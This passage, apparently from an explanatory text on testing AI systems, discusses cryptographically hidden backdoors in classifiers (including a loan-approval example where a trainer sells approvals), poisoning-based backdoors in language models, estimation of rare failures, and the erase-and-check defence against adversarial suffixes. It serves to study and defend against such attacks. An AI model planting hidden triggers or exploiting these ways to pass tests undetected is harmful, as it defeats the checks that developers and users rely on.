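Someone who trains a model can build in a failure that gives no feedback to a search. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for classifiers, using *digital signatures*. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature.

Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm adds a hidden check for a valid signature encoded in minor details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount requested. Applications without a signature get the normal decision. The firm can then charge applicants to adjust those details so that the model always approves their loans.

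If the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions, no efficient method will find any application that the altered model treats differently from the original. (An efficient method is one whose running time doesn't grow too quickly with the size of the problem.) Testing with a covering array is one such method, so if the original model would pass an array that the bank has the computing power to run, the altered model will pass it too. Even if the bank obtains some signed applications, it cannot work out how to sign a new one.

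The proof assumes that the trainer is malicious, that the tester has limited computing power and sees only outputs, and that the signature scheme is secure. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such triggers, or that anyone has planted one in a commercial assistant. For two simple training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues also prove, under different cryptographic assumptions, that a backdoor can be hidden even from a tester who has the weights and the training data.

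An attacker who controls less of the training process has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on some of its training examples. Training cannot install a trigger rule that is too hard to learn. If training can install the rule from, say, 500 labelled examples, then a defender with 500 labelled examples of their own can recover it by running the same training procedure.

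Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the secret was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

This is reassuring about some kinds of poisoned data, but it gives little help to a tester whose model has passed a coverage test. Kaneko's defender has the weights and a representative set of inputs that do and don't set off the trigger, while the tester doesn't know of any trigger. To argue that a model contains no planted failures, a company therefore needs evidence about who trained it and how. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways a trainer could prove that it ran an agreed procedure correctly, including the random choices, but they expect these methods to be difficult when the client is also paying for the trainer's expertise.

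### Estimating failures too rare to sample

For failures that give some feedback, testers can use *adaptive* attack testing, in which they know how the defences work and adjust their search to get around them, as an attacker would. One working attack shows that the system can fail. If testers find none, they have shown only that a search of that kind, with that much effort, was unsuccessful.

Jones and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that such a search can find failures too rare to come up in practice, and can miss others by changing the wrong part of the input or getting stuck. The force of the objection about rarity depends on who the users are. A failure that no ordinary user would ever meet is a false alarm for the company's internal summariser, but an adversary would look for it deliberately.

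Jones and colleagues instead forecast how risk grows with the number of requests. Each request has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds to it with the behaviour in question. Testers can estimate this probability even when it is very small, and then measure how the highest values rise as they test more requests. Suppose the highest probability is one in a million among 1,000 requests, one in 100,000 among 10,000 requests, and one in 10,000 among 100,000. Testers who have not seen a single failure can then forecast that, if the trend continues, some request among the first 10 million will have a 1% chance of causing one.

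Such a forecast is more informative than a list of passes, but it assumes that the trend continues and that future requests come from the same source as the tested ones. An attack breaks the second assumption. Developers can keep updating the forecast after release, and a rising maximum would indicate that the model was getting closer to a failure.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) addresses the more basic problem of estimating the probability of an output too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. Testers must first specify the distribution that inputs are drawn from. One family of methods, *importance sampling*, searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then gives less weight to inputs that the search draws too often. An input drawn a thousand times too often counts for a thousandth as much. The other methods run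 the model on ordinary inputs, fit a probability distribution to its internal scores for each token, and extrapolate to the rare output.

In small transformers, both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. A later paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), covers probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. In that study, the rare event is the model ranking a particular token as its top choice for the next token. A harmful answer would be harder to handle, because it can take many forms and someone has to judge whether it is harmful.

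An estimate of one in a billion could reassure a company whose users don't search for failures. But if it applied to random ten-token endings, of which there are about 10⁴⁷, then about 10³⁸ of them would cause failures. The testers would know that an adversary had something to find, which they could not have learned from a million passes. Wu and Hilton suggest using such estimates in training, so that developers reduce the probability of a failure even when they have no example of it. They also say that stronger guarantees about worst-case performance will require new methods.

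### Guarantees against small edits

A different kind of evidence covers every edit of a limited size. Zhou and colleagues mention a defence called *erase-and-check*, which removes tokens from a request one after another and runs a safety filter on what remains. Suppose the filter recognises a harmful request, and an attacker appends a suffix of up to twenty tokens. The defence checks the full text and the twenty versions with one to twenty tokens removed from the end. One of these 21 texts is the original request, so the filter flags it and the assistant refuses.

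The argument doesn't depend on what the tokens are or how the attacker found them. With a vocabulary of 50,000, it covers about 10⁹⁴ twenty-token endings. It assumes nothing about interaction order and, unlike SmoothLLM's calculation, doesn't require suffixes to be fragile.

The guarantee doesn't cover a suffix longer than the limit, such as one of 21 tokens, or a request that the attacker has completely reworded. Covering tokens inserted at any position takes much more computation, because there are 161,700 ways to remove three tokens from a text of 100. Extra checks also create more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, and its errors on the 21 versions were independent, the assistant would refuse 19% of harmless requests.

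Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence against planted triggers that adds random noise to the input. It works only if the defender knows how large the attacker's edits can be. A malicious trainer who knows how much noise the defender will add can design a trigger that survives it.

A certified defence can make a coverage test more valuable. With erase-and-check, a harmful request with a short adversarial suffix is caught if the filter recognises the same request without the suffix. The company can test whether it does on ordinary text, using a covering array over language, role-play and length. Testing accidental combinations then also gives some evidence about adversarial ones, as long as the suffix is within the length limit.

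### Wording the claim

Suppose the company repeats each test in the pairwise array 300 times and finds no unwanted answers. It could truthfully say that the assistant passed a safety test with 100% pairwise coverage, but many readers would take this to mean far more than it does. A statement that matched the evidence would read more like this:

> We tested the current version of the assistant with the sampling settings used in the product. We varied the language (English or Swahili) and length of the harmful requests, whether they used role-play, and whether the assistant had access to the web-search tool. Five tests covered every pair of levels of these factors. For each test, we drew 300 requests at random from the collection described in the appendix and sampled one answer to each. Our graders found no unwanted answers. If any pair of levels caused unwanted answers to at least 1% of such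 requests, whatever the other levels were, we would have had at least a 95% chance of observing one, provided our graders recognise unwanted answers reliably. These tests may miss failures that need three or four of the factors together. They do not cover other languages or requests that someone has optimized to make the assistant fail. We report our search for such optimized requests separately.

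The 1% figure applies only to requests drawn from the collection. If the company had also varied the strength of typing errors, it would need to say which strengths it tested, since Wan and Wang found that models can pass at maximum strength and still fail at milder settings. The company would have to rerun the tests after retraining the assistant or changing how it samples answers.

With only four factors, the company could run all sixteen cells 300 times each, for 4,800 runs. It could then remove the sentence about failures that need three or four factors, but it would have to keep the one about other languages and optimized requests.
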